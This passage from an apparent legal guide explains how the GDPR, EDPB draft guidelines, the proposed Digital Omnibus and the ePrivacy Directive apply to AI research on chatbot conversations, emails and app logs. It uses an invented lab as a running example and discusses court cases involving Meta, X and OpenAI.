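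Adamczuk (2026), in *EDPB Draft Guidelines comments*, warns of a "quasi-certification model" that could exclude industrial research, AI research and citizen science. This warning overstates the draft, which does not require all six factors, but an ethics committee may well treat them as a checklist. The Guild (2026), a university association, wants stricter wording on verifiability and a declaration of conflicts of interest. It also finds the draft unclear about projects that miss some of the factors. This is the most serious gap for researchers, because the draft does not explain whether, for example, a missing publication matters more than a missing qualification.

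Another objection concerns timing. The Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Privacy Next criticises the EDPB for building its own framework while lawmakers are still debating that definition. Unesco Chair E2S (2026), a research ethics group in Toulouse, asks why the draft cites a proposal that nobody has adopted.

*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the Commission's definition in full. The definition closely matches the EDPB's factors on ethics, aims and contribution, but does not mention peer review, publication or independence. If it became law in that form, the company with the undocumented model would have a better argument that its project counts as scientific research, though it would still have to show that it aims to add to general knowledge.

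Wyber reports that members of the European Parliament have proposed conflicting amendments. Some would confirm that training and testing AI systems can be scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. Others would exclude AI development and training, so even a university lab fine-tuning a model could be unable to rely on the research rules. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in late November 2026, calls for a definition based on the nature and methods of the research, whatever its expected application.

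The presumption of compatibility looks more secure, since the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an early draft of the member states' position, kept it. Until the law is settled, a lab that documents its methods and its plans to publish should find it easier to meet most of the competing definitions.

### Scoring the invented lab and its partners

Suppose the lab wants to find out whether fine-tuning a model on real conversations makes it better at detecting when it has misinterpreted a request. The lab has a written protocol and ethical approval, and it will publish its methods and results. The second university wants to use the app logs to study late-night phone use, but has only a one-page outline and has not applied for ethical approval. The US company wants to use the conversations to improve its own assistant and plans to publish nothing.

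| Factor | The lab | Second university | US company, improving its own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Met | Not yet: it needs a fuller plan | Probably met |
| Ethics | Met | Not yet: it needs approval | Not shown |
| Verifiability | Met | Met, if it commits to publishing | Not met |
| Independence | Met | Met | Partly: qualified staff, but no freedom to publish |
| Aims | Met | Met | Not met |
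| Contribution | Met | Probably met | Possible, but hard to prove |

The lab's study qualifies as scientific research, but publishing the 2,000 conversations raises a separate problem. An open test set would help others check the results, but the EDPB considers publishing directly identifiable data appropriate only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the data subject's consent. The lab could instead publish its results and let other researchers run tests on the conversations under controlled access.

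The second university's project can probably qualify as scientific research once it has a proper plan and ethical approval, and the lab should wait for both before sharing the logs.

On these facts, the company's project does not qualify as scientific research. Since the lab collected the conversations for research, it would have to apply the compatibility test before sharing them for product development, and volunteers who joined a university study would be unlikely to expect that use. If the company only labelled conversations on the lab's instructions, it would not have to meet the six factors itself, because the EDPB counts sorting and labelling data for a research project as part of the research.

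## Choosing a legal basis for sharing and training

Even when a project counts as scientific research, the controller must choose a legal basis for each use of the data before that use begins. For a project like the invented lab's, three of the six bases in Article 6 are realistic: consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interest. They differ most in who can rely on them and in what happens when someone no longer wants their data used.

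| Legal basis | Who can rely on it | What it requires | If a person wants the use to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Any controller whose data subjects are free to refuse | A clear choice about a stated purpose or area of research | The controller must stop, and must delete or anonymise the data unless it has another basis |
| Public interest | A body with a research task in EU or national law | The use is necessary for that task | The controller may refuse if the use is necessary for the task |
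| Legitimate interest | Mainly private bodies | A legitimate interest, a necessary use and a favourable balance | The controller must stop unless it has compelling grounds or the research also serves a public interest |

### Consent

Most labs that recruit volunteers already have a signed consent form, because research ethics usually requires one. That form records an agreement to take part in a study, but it may not meet the GDPR's requirement that consent to the use of data be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on research, a lab can ask for both kinds of consent in one form if people can clearly tell the requests apart. It can also ask for agreement as an ethical safeguard while relying on a different legal basis for using the data. The form should then explain this, since volunteers may otherwise believe that withdrawing their agreement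 ends every use of their data.

Consent can cover one project or many. With specific consent, a volunteer agrees to a project the lab has already planned. With broad consent, the volunteer agrees to an area of research before the lab knows which projects it will run. With dynamic consent, the lab asks the volunteer anew for each project or stage once it knows the purpose. A lab can also start with broad consent and ask again when a project falls outside the agreed area or would surprise the volunteers.

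Broad consent brings extra duties, because volunteers know less about what they are agreeing to. The lab should publish details of each project and offer something like a newsletter, so that volunteers can follow the work and decide whether to withdraw. It should also consider an expiry date and an independent body to review new projects. In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of university hospitals asks patients to agree to research in a list of medical disciplines. The hospitals collect data under this consent for five years and then have to ask again, though researchers may keep using the older data for a fixed period. An ethics committee approves each project.

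"AI research" is too vague a purpose for consent, just as "machine learning" is too vague a reason for storing data. Either could mean face recognition or a spam filter. The description must let the controller work out which data it needs and let data subjects understand what they are accepting. The EDPB also accepts an expected result, such as better treatments, in place of a field of research. A better consent form would name a narrower topic, informal requests, and state that the lab will fine-tune and test language models on the volunteer's chatbot conversations. It should also state whether companies will receive the data and whether the lab plans to publish conversations or release the model, because someone happy to help a university may object to any of these.

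Payment does not invalidate consent, but the lab has to consider whether it influenced the decision. According to the EDPB, compensation for lost earnings is normally harmless, while a sum that forms a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to be a problem. An hour's wages for exporting a chat history would rarely sway anyone, but €400 might well sway a student who lives on €900 a month. Unequal power raises the same concern. The EDPB's draft mentions prisoners, pupils and unemployed people, and a professor who asks their own students for private messages is in a similar position. If a lab doubts that people are free to refuse, the EDPB advises it to choose another legal basis.

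Consent has two further drawbacks for personal digital records. Volunteers can withdraw it at any time, and the lab then has to stop using their data, though earlier uses remain lawful. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If a volunteer shares a conversation about their sister's divorce, the volunteer's consent doesn't cover the sister's personal data in it.

### Public interest

A research task set out in law can cover everyone in the records, including the sister, and one person's objection need not end the research. But the task must come from EU or national law. A project does not qualify just because it would benefit the public.

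The law has to be publicly available, clear and foreseeable in its effects, but it need not describe the project. A statute can authorise an institution to do research in a field without specifying the methods. The EDPB lists Finland's Data Protection Act, France's Research Code and Sweden's law on higher education among the laws intended to provide this basis. A private institute can rely on such a law if it covers the institute's activities. Foreign laws do not count, so a US company could not rely on a research mandate from its own government.

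The use of data must also be necessary for the task and proportionate to it. A lab should record the exact provision it relies on and explain why the project falls within it. A reviewer should not accept "we are a public university", because the university's task may not cover everything its staff do, such as supplying data for a company's product.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they process data to perform their tasks. If no law gives a public university a suitable research task, consent is usually the only remaining legal basis.

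### Legitimate interest

A private body that has no research task set out in law can consider legitimate interest as its legal basis. It must show that it has a legitimate interest, that using the data is necessary for that interest, and that the data subjects' interests and rights do not outweigh it. The maker of the bus timetable app, for example, would have to show all three before giving its logs to the university.

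A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Scientific research qualifies whether or not anyone profits from it. The interest can belong to a third party, so the app maker can rely on the university's interest in studying how people plan journeys.

Necessity depends on whether a less intrusive method would work as well. If the university only wants to know which stops are busiest, it doesn't need individual logs because daily totals would be enough. If it wants to study how people change their plans after a delay, it needs sequences of searches by the same person, but probably not account names or exact addresses.

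In the balancing step, the app maker considers how sharing the data could affect its users and what they would reasonably expect. Bus searches can reveal where someone lives and how often they visit a hospital, and few people expect a timetable app to pass this on. However, the EDPB allows a controller to give "significant weight" to scientific research because it benefits society, provided the project qualifies as research.

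Safeguards can change the result of weighing the interests, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Letting every user opt out before the transfer without giving a reason would count, but a mandatory impact assessment would not. If the remaining risks still outweigh the benefits, the app maker must add safeguards and weigh the interests again. If no safeguards are sufficient, it must find another legal basis or not share the logs.

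### Companies that trained AI on user data

Technology companies have relied on legitimate interest to train AI on far more data than any university lab holds. Legal challenges to this practice have had mixed results so far, and several ended without a ruling on the legal basis.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told users in June 2024 that it would train AI on their content without asking for consent. It postponed the plan after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In April 2025 it announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and their exchanges with its chatbot. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order against training on the public posts. The case did not cover the chatbot exchanges.

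The court refused the order on 23 May 2025. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis and applied the three-part test, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the court found training AI to be a legitimate purpose that required large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and that no less intrusive method would have been equally effective. It also found that Meta's interest prevailed in the balancing step, noting that users had known of the plan since 2024 and could object. The court took into account that some of the data concerned minors and third parties (facultas, 2025).

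The judgment is a weak precedent. It is final, but the court made only a summary review, and the parties can still bring a full case. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that the judgment does not bind other courts. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, criticises the judges for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish authority issued the night before the hearing. In that release, the authority accepted that Meta could go ahead with certain safeguards, but cited no provision of the GDPR.

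Accounts of the hearing also differ. heise online reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner considered it legally possible to train on posts published since mid-2024. Two people who attended told Pesch that the commissioner had serious concerns and planned to stop the training in Germany. Both accounts could be true if he was mainly worried about older posts. He dropped the plan after the judgment. A Dutch foundation then asked a court in Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, but the court dismissed the application in August 2025 for lack of urgency.

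The Irish authority supervises many large technology companies because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. It did not prohibit Meta's training, but asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. It had been stricter with X, which was training its chatbot, Grok, on public posts and let users opt out. In 2024 the authority took X to Ireland's High Court. According to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*, X agreed to stop permanently and the authority ended the case. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into how X used public posts to train Grok, including whether this was lawful. The authority appears not to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

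In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports the Garante's finding that OpenAI had trained the chatbot on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, supported by a written assessment and ways for people to opt out (Chiara, 2025). A lab that writes its assessment after training has begun risks a similar finding.

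The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead. The court held that the Garante lost its power to act once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, which the authorities recognised in February 2024. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stresses.

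The Cologne court was the only one of these to weigh the interests, and it did so for posts that users had chosen to make public. Its reasoning does not easily apply to private messages or chatbot conversations, because the people who write them expect far fewer readers.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle the question through its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presents the package as a way to cut compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029. The parts that matter most to AI researchers are the definition of personal data, the rules on research and a new article on AI.

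The Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition in its position of 21 October 2026.

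*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Council's new Article 25a keeps part of the idea. In line with the CJEU's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone in them, so the article would mostly confirm the present position on the second university's app logs. Passing the data to someone who can identify those people would again count as processing personal data. The EDPB would explain how to apply this, whereas the Commission had wanted the power to set criteria itself.

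The Commission proposed a definition of research and restated the presumption of compatibility. The EDPB and EDPS warned against confusing that presumption with lawfulness. EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed the first Council draft because it appeared to drop the change to the definition of research (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). White's account of the October position does not mention a research definition either, so a lab should not plan on having one.

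In Article 88c, the Commission named legitimate interest as a possible basis for developing and operating AI. The EDPB and EDPS supported this on condition that lawmakers added safeguards. The member states rejected the article in their April draft (Agence Europe, 2026), but by October they had restored it as Article 88bis.

Under the Council's version, a controller could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. According to Cornelißen, the controller would still have to weigh that interest against those of data subjects. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training data could include special categories of data only incidentally. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away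 from third parties.

A smaller change would apply to data breaches. Labs would have to report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to create a high risk for the people affected, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

#### The arguments for and against

The best argument for the AI article is legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that developers often already rely on legitimate interest, but that its use for training has been legally contested. The Cologne judgment did not end that dispute, and a developer operating in 27 countries would benefit from a common answer. Aura Salla, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, also argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports her call for "a genuine deregulation agenda" (in translation) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden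 über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

Some supporters of reform thought the Council had been too timid. In June 2026, before the AI article returned, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that much of what remained had moved into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance. *Digital Omnibus* (2026) doubts that even the Commission's AI article would help companies much, because they would still have to assess the data, purpose and risks in each case.

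The privacy organisation noyb opposes the article, and its founder, the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the result "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies could use almost any personal data they hold "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. noyb regards the added safeguards as empty, because the GDPR's right to object and its duty to take protective measures would apply anyway. It also expects large American companies to gain most, since few European firms have comparable data or capital.

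noyb is probably right about the safeguards, but it goes too far in claiming that AI processing would automatically be lawful. If the balancing test remains, some uses would still fail it. The article could nevertheless influence close cases, because a company could argue that lawmakers had already accepted AI training as a normal use of legitimate interest. That would matter most for private developers. A public university performing its research task would still be unable to use this basis.

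Several member states also had objections. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in an otherwise technology-neutral law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's final position. Germany had pressed for wider exemptions from the GDPR, so its vote was not a defence of stricter privacy rules. Its complaints included the lack of an impact assessment and weak protection for trade secrets.

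Parliament is further from agreement. Salla shares responsibility for the proposal with Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat who rejects any compromise on data protection, and the two have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, so the lab has to choose its legal bases under the current GDPR.

### A basis for each of the lab's plans

The lab should rely on public interest for the fine-tuning if national law gives the university a research task that covers the project. The volunteers' consent could not cover the many other people mentioned in the conversations. The lab should still ask the volunteers to agree, as an ethical safeguard, and explain that their agreement is not its legal basis. If no law covers the project, the lab needs consent that includes training a model, and it would have to remove the other people from the conversations.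 In either case, special categories of data need a separate exception under Article 9, which may require explicit consent.

The legal basis for sharing the data depends on the recipient. The second university can rely on its own research task to study the app logs. The lab can supply them under its own task if the law covers cooperation with other researchers, as a general research mandate may well do. If the second university were private and had no such mandate, it could consider legitimate interest, and the weight the EDPB gives to research would help its case.

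If the US company only labels conversations for the lab, the lab's own legal basis covers the work. But supplying data to improve the company's product is unlikely to be part of the university's public task, so the lab should ask volunteers for specific consent that names the company and the product. It should make this request separately from the request to join the study. Valid consent would also make the compatibility test unnecessary. The lab should send only the conversations of volunteers who agree, after removing other people's data. If it cannot reliably remove that data, it should not share the conversations for this purpose.

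For an open test set, specific consent is again the safest choice. The lab should show each volunteer the edited conversations it wants to publish, because few people remember what they typed to a chatbot a year ago. It should also warn volunteers that if they withdraw later, the lab can take down its own copy but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, which is a serious weakness of relying on consent for an open release. Controlled access for other researchers would avoid much of this problem, and the lab could base it on public interest if its legal task extends to sharing research data. Unless an open download is essential to the research, the lab should choose controlled access.

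## Handling sensitive content and other people in the records

Most collections of messages or conversations need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Article 9 forbids the use of data about people's health, sex lives, religion and politics unless an exception applies, and people write about these subjects without being asked. They also write to and about other people, who never agreed to take part in a study. A survey designer can avoid both problems by leaving questions out, but a lab that collects free text doesn't know what people have written until it has the text.

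### Sensitive facts that nobody set out to collect

Article 9 covers data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A message saying "I was diagnosed with MS last week" clearly qualifies, but two CJEU judgments interpret Article 9 as also covering much less obvious material.

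The first case came from Lithuania, where the law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an authority published the declarations online with the name of each person's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself. In August 2022 the CJEU held that publishing such data counts as processing special categories of personal data. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but "concerning" health or sex life. The court declined to read "concerning" as requiring a more direct link between the data and the sensitive information, because that would have weakened the protection.

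*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, decided in July 2023, concerned Facebook's practice of recording its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking them to their accounts. The CJEU held that a visit alone can reveal sensitive information, even if the user types nothing. It makes no difference whether the information is correct, whether the company wanted it, or whether it concerns the user or somebody else. The same reasoning could apply to app-usage logs, since regular use of a prayer app or a dating app for gay men may reveal the user's religion or sexual orientation. A lab can reduce the problem by storing only a broad category for each app.

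It is less clear how certain the inference has to be. In October 2023, Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, set the threshold at a "high degree of certainty" in *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities*, unless the controller intends to draw the inference. In one of its examples, a municipality analyses the routes of its home-care vehicles. The addresses suggest that someone there may be receiving care, but the authority does not treat them as health data, because the municipality cannot tell with enough certainty who gets help or what kind. A year later, the CJEU treated customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research cite that judgment and treat any data from which sensitive information can be deduced as sensitive. A lab outside Denmark would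 be unwise to rely on the Danish threshold, and even a Danish lab should treat it with caution.

Under the Meta judgment, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This is the judgment's most important point for an unfiltered set of conversations. If only 1 in 100 of the invented lab's 200,000 conversations contained something sensitive, a filter that found 95% of those 2,000 would still leave 100. The lab should therefore find an exception that covers the whole collection and treat filtering as an additional safeguard.

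Filtering conversations about illness or faith out of a test set would also make a model look safer than it is, because these are among the conversations in which a chatbot's misunderstandings do the most harm.

Anyone who processes special categories of data on a large scale must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. A conversation about a drink-driving conviction falls under Article 10 instead of Article 9, and a private body needs explicit authorisation in law to use it.

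### Explicit consent and data made public

Explicit consent is the most straightforward exception for the volunteers' own data. The volunteer has to agree expressly to the use of sensitive data, for example by ticking a box next to a sentence that mentions such data. According to the EDPB, this consent can be broad or dynamic, like ordinary consent. A lab that relies on a public-interest task as its legal basis can still use explicit consent for Article 9, as long as the form explains the purpose of each. If a volunteer withdraws explicit consent, the lab needs another exception to keep using that person's sensitive data.

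Researchers who collect posts from social media more often turn to the exception for data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". "Manifestly" sets a high threshold: the person must have taken a deliberate step that clearly shows they wanted anyone at all to be able to see the data. The EDPB wants researchers to check the platform's settings and verify that a post becomes public only after the user has made an informed choice to publish it. If a platform makes posts public by default, their visibility is weak evidence that users intended to make them public.

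In the EDPB's example, a private psychology institute wants to study how heavy use of social media affects young adults, using health information from public profiles. It reads the platform's privacy policy, tests the settings and finds that profiles are public only if users choose to make them public. It can then rely on this exception, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. The institute also pseudonymises the data, informs the users through the platform and lets them object.

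The example is easier than most real cases because the institute needs only what people disclosed about themselves. The exception does not cover what they disclosed about others, such as a brother's depression mentioned in a public post. It also covers only the facts they disclosed. Someone who mentions their diabetes in a public video has not made the rest of their health information public.

The exception rarely covers personal digital records. The CJEU held that people do not make their visit to a website public merely by visiting it, so the exception does not cover browsing histories. Clicking "Like" or filling in a form makes the information public only if the user has knowingly chosen to show it to an unlimited number of people. Emails and private messages go to chosen recipients, and chatbot conversations normally have no human audience. A user who sends a friend a link to a chatbot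 conversation has not clearly chosen to publish the conversation.

### National research laws in Germany and Denmark

The remaining exception for research depends on EU or national law, which must be proportionate and provide specific safeguards for data subjects. The EDPB lists examples of such laws from seven countries, including Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, but has not assessed whether they meet the GDPR's standard. A controller must show that the law applies to its study and that it has taken the measures the law requires. The controller may need more safeguards if the project creates risks that lawmakers did not anticipate, which is quite possible when the law predates language models.

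Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets a controller use special categories of personal data without consent if research requires it and the controller's interests "substantially outweigh" those of the data subject, according to the English text in DSGVO-Portal's *FDPA Part 2*. Section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act sets conditions instead of balancing interests. Datatilsynet explains that the processing must be solely for a statistical or scientific study, the study must be of substantial importance to society, and the data must be necessary for it.

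| | Germany, section 27 | Denmark, section 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The controller's interests substantially outweigh the data subject's | The study is of substantial importance to society |
| Data on criminal offences | Not covered | Covered |
| Later use outside research | Possible with a new legal basis and exception | Forbidden, even with consent |
| Publishing personal data | Only with consent, or if indispensable for findings on contemporary history | Needs the authority's permission for a scientific journal |
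| Rights of access, correction and objection | Limited where they would seriously impair the research | Do not apply while the data serve only research |

The invented lab planned to ask volunteers for specific consent before giving conversations to a US company for product development, but the rules in the row on later use could prevent this. According to White & Case's *GDPR Guide to National Implementation*, data processed under section 10 may later be used only for research or statistics, even if the data subject agrees to another use, and this limit also applies to ordinary data processed for the same study. A Danish lab would therefore have to give up the handover or avoid relying on section 10 for those conversations from the start, while a German lab could still ask volunteers for consent.

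Sharing data for research is easier in Denmark. A researcher who discloses data under section 10 normally collects a declaration from the recipient, as Aarhus University's *scientific research purposes* instructs its staff to do. Researchers need the authority's permission instead if they disclose data for processing outside the GDPR's territorial scope or for publication in a scientific journal. Aarhus University's *The scientific research purposes exemption* tells researchers to apply for permission to publish sensitive data even if they have anonymised them, unless they rely on consent. This is stricter than the GDPR, which does not cover truly anonymous data, but it is a sensible precaution because data described as "anonymised" have often only had the names removed.

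An open download of sensitive conversations is hard to reconcile with either the German or the Danish law. The German section would require consent in almost every case. In Denmark, the lab could not ensure that everyone who downloaded the file used it for research.

The rules can differ within a country as well as between countries. In Germany, Section 27 applies to private institutes and federal bodies, but most public universities follow their own state's data protection law, which has its own research clause. Danish law also protects people's data for ten years after their death, so an old email archive can contain more data subjects under Danish law than under German law. Partners in a joint study should each identify the provision that applies to them before they agree on a common dataset.

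### People who never volunteered

Suppose a volunteer gives a lab an email in which her friend Anna describes her own divorce. The volunteer's consent covers only the volunteer's data, and having a copy of the email does not give her authority to consent for Anna or Anna's husband.

The GDPR's exemption for personal and household activities has covered the volunteer until now. The preamble describes these activities as having no connection to professional or commercial ones, so she can search Anna's emails or read them aloud to her sister without needing a legal basis. A university's research is a professional activity, so the exemption ends, at the latest, when the lab receives the file.

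Handing over the messages is less certain to count as a household activity. The CJEU reads the exemption narrowly. In its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, it refused the exemption to a woman who described her fellow parish workers on a public web page. Giving a file to one lab under a duty of confidentiality exposes Anna far less than a web page would, but it is hardly a household activity either. A lab should not leave its volunteers to bear the risk that the exemption does not apply. It can limit that risk by asking only for the data it needs and by taking responsibility, in its protocol, for the correspondents' data.

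The lab needs its own legal basis for using Anna's data, which can be a public-interest task. If she mentions her antidepressants, the lab also needs an Article 9 exception. She has not given explicit consent, and a private email is not manifestly public, so the exception has to come from national research law. The lawfulness of a study that uses sensitive content about third parties can therefore depend almost entirely on where the lab is.

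### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their personal data from someone else. The lab should tell Anna who holds her data, where the data came from, what the lab will do with them and on what legal basis, who will receive them and how she can exercise her rights. It has at most a month to do this, or less if it contacts her or passes the data on before then.

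The GDPR has exceptions to its notice requirement, but the EDPB says controllers must interpret them narrowly and not use them routinely. One applies if giving notice is impossible, for example because the lab cannot find any contact details despite reasonable efforts. This will often be the case for chat messages, in which people appear as "Mum" or "Jonas from work". The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone in order to comply, and building a directory of the volunteers' relatives would make their privacy worse.

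Another exception applies if notifying people would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB mentions large numbers of people, outdated contact details and datasets more than ten years old as relevant factors. The controller weighs the effort against the effect on people of not being told. A thousand mailboxes with 300 correspondents each could involve up to 300,000 people, but every email carries an address, and the EDPB does not accept large numbers as an excuse if the controller can easily obtain many of the contact details. Effort alone is therefore a weak argument for not notifying people who appear in recent emails.

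A better reason for not writing to Anna may be that the letter would harm the volunteer by revealing that she had handed over a friend's confidences. The EDPB recognises this danger in its example of interviews with possible victims of domestic violence, where informing the alleged abusers could endanger the people interviewed. However, the researchers in that example have a statutory duty of secrecy, which many machine-learning labs do not. National law may also permit withholding notice. Denmark, for instance, lets a controller do so if essential private interests override the data subject's interest in receiving it, according to White & Case.

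The GDPR also excuses a controller from notifying people individually if doing so would seriously impair the research. In the EDPB's example, researchers study reports of suspected child abuse, and the people under suspicion would inevitably object if they knew. A lab that studies chatbot errors would struggle to make the same argument. Some correspondents might well object, but one purpose of notice is to let them do so.

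The EDPB still expects a lab that uses any of these research exceptions to publish information that reaches as many of the people concerned as possible, through a website, notices in places they visit, advertising or associations that represent them. It also expects safeguards such as pseudonymisation and ethical review. The correspondents of 1,000 volunteers have no newspaper or clinic in common, so a project web page is the obvious choice. The lab could also give volunteers a short text to forward to anyone they feel able to tell.

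### What each remedy costs the dataset

Deleting the other side of a conversation removes most of the correspondents' own words, but the lab also has to delete the text quoted at the bottom of replies. The volunteer's remaining messages can still reveal a good deal about other people, as in "so sorry about the biopsy, Anna". Deletion also removes what the volunteer was replying to, so the data become useless for training a model to answer email or testing whether it can follow a group chat, though they might still suit a study of spelling or dialect. With chatbot conversations, deleting the other side does not protect third parties, because the other side is a machine and the third parties appear in the volunteer's own messages.

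Masking names does much less harm to the data's usefulness for research. If the lab replaces each name with a consistent label, such as "Person A", a model can still work out who promised what to whom, which would be impossible if everyone had the same label. But masking leaves the sensitive content in place, and it does not make people anonymous. As long as the lab can link a conversation to a volunteer, "my sister" may identify one woman. Automated masking also misses some names, so it is not enough by itself to justify publishing the records.

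Asking everyone for consent would respect their wishes best, but it would also do the most damage to a collection of group chats. If 70% of people say yes, independently of one another, the lab keeps 70% of chats between a volunteer and one other person, 24% of those with four other people (0.7⁴), and under 3% of those with ten. Friends probably tend to answer alike, so somewhat more of the larger group chats would survive. Even so, the remaining chats would come mainly from small groups on good terms. Messages from landlords, creditors and former partners would mostly disappear, along with many of the exchanges in which people misunderstand each other.

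Public notice can replace individual notice only when an exception applies, and it provides neither a legal basis nor an exception under Article 9. Few correspondents would see it. Researchers may want to rely on it alone because it removes nothing from the dataset, but it is best combined with masking and restricted access. Reviewers should be suspicious of a protocol whose only protection for third parties is a notice on a web page.

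### The emails that volunteers pasted

Suppose 6,000 of the invented lab's conversations include an email from someone else. In one, a volunteer pastes a message from a colleague, Marta, who will miss a deadline because her chemotherapy starts on Monday. The volunteer asks for a kind reply. The chatbot writes one about the deadline, and the volunteer complains that it ignored the illness.

The lab wants to study misunderstandings like this one, and its most sensitive detail makes it useful, because the complaint makes no sense without the pasted email. Masking Marta's name does not hide her from anyone who knows where the volunteer works. Asking her permission would mean telling her that a colleague had shared her diagnosis with a chatbot and then with a university.

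The lab could instead rewrite the email. For example, an invented colleague might miss the deadline because of a flood at home, and the chatbot's reply could ignore the flood. Someone would have to adjust the later messages to match. At ten minutes each, rewriting all 6,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours. The lab might therefore rewrite only the 300 most instructive, which would take 50 hours, and delete the pasted text from the others. Replacing the deleted text with a neutral description, such as "email from a landlord about a repair", would keep some of those conversations usable. The lab should drop any that no longer make sense.

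Until the lab has done this, it holds Marta's health data and needs an exception to do so. In Denmark it could rely on section 10 if it can show that the study is of substantial importance to society, which is not obvious for research on chatbot errors. In Germany a public university would rely on its state's research clause. If no such law covers the project, the volunteers have to remove pasted emails before they hand anything over, and the lab loses these conversations.

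If the lab may keep the originals while it edits them, it should restrict access to the few people doing that work and publish a notice on the project page. It should delete the originals once the edited versions are ready, unless others need them to verify the results. It should write individually to people like Marta only if it has their contact details and no exception applies, and it should settle this with the ethics committee before collection begins. It should not send any pasted email in its original form to the US company or include one in the public test set.

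## Obtaining records from users, platforms and the public web

A lab can get personal digital records from the people who created them, from the platforms that store them or from public web pages. In almost every case, though, a separate EU law rules out getting emails and private messages from the companies that deliver them.

### Why an email provider cannot hand over mail

Even if a webmail company is willing to give a lab 10,000 mailboxes, it needs its users' consent. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law, forbids anyone other than the users to intercept or store communications without the consent of the users concerned. Both the sender and the recipient of an email are users, so the mailbox owner's consent does not cover the people who wrote to her. The directive allows the company to store mail as far as delivery requires, and allows national law to authorise access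 for purposes such as criminal investigation, but it has no exception for research. The same protection covers traffic data, so the company would need consent even to send only dates and addresses.

These rules now cover webmail and messaging apps, because a wider definition of "electronic communications service" has applied since December 2020. In 2019 the CJEU held that Gmail did not meet the earlier definition.

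Unlike the provider, a volunteer is one of the users, so the directive does not stop her from saving her mail and showing it to a researcher, but her correspondents still have their rights under the GDPR.

Chatbot conversations probably fall outside Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive, because the person is writing to a machine rather than to another user. A chatbot company could therefore share conversations for research if it had a legal basis under the GDPR and an Article 9 exception for the sensitive ones, although the GDPR does not require it to give researchers any data.

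Article 5(3) of the directive also applies to labs directly. Anyone reading information stored on a person's phone or computer normally needs that person's consent, even if the information is not personal data. The exceptions cover access needed to transmit a communication or strictly necessary for an online service the person has requested. A research app that reads a phone's usage history will rarely qualify for either. A public university that relies on its research task as the legal basis for analysing app logs may therefore still need consent to copy them from the phone.

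### Data donation

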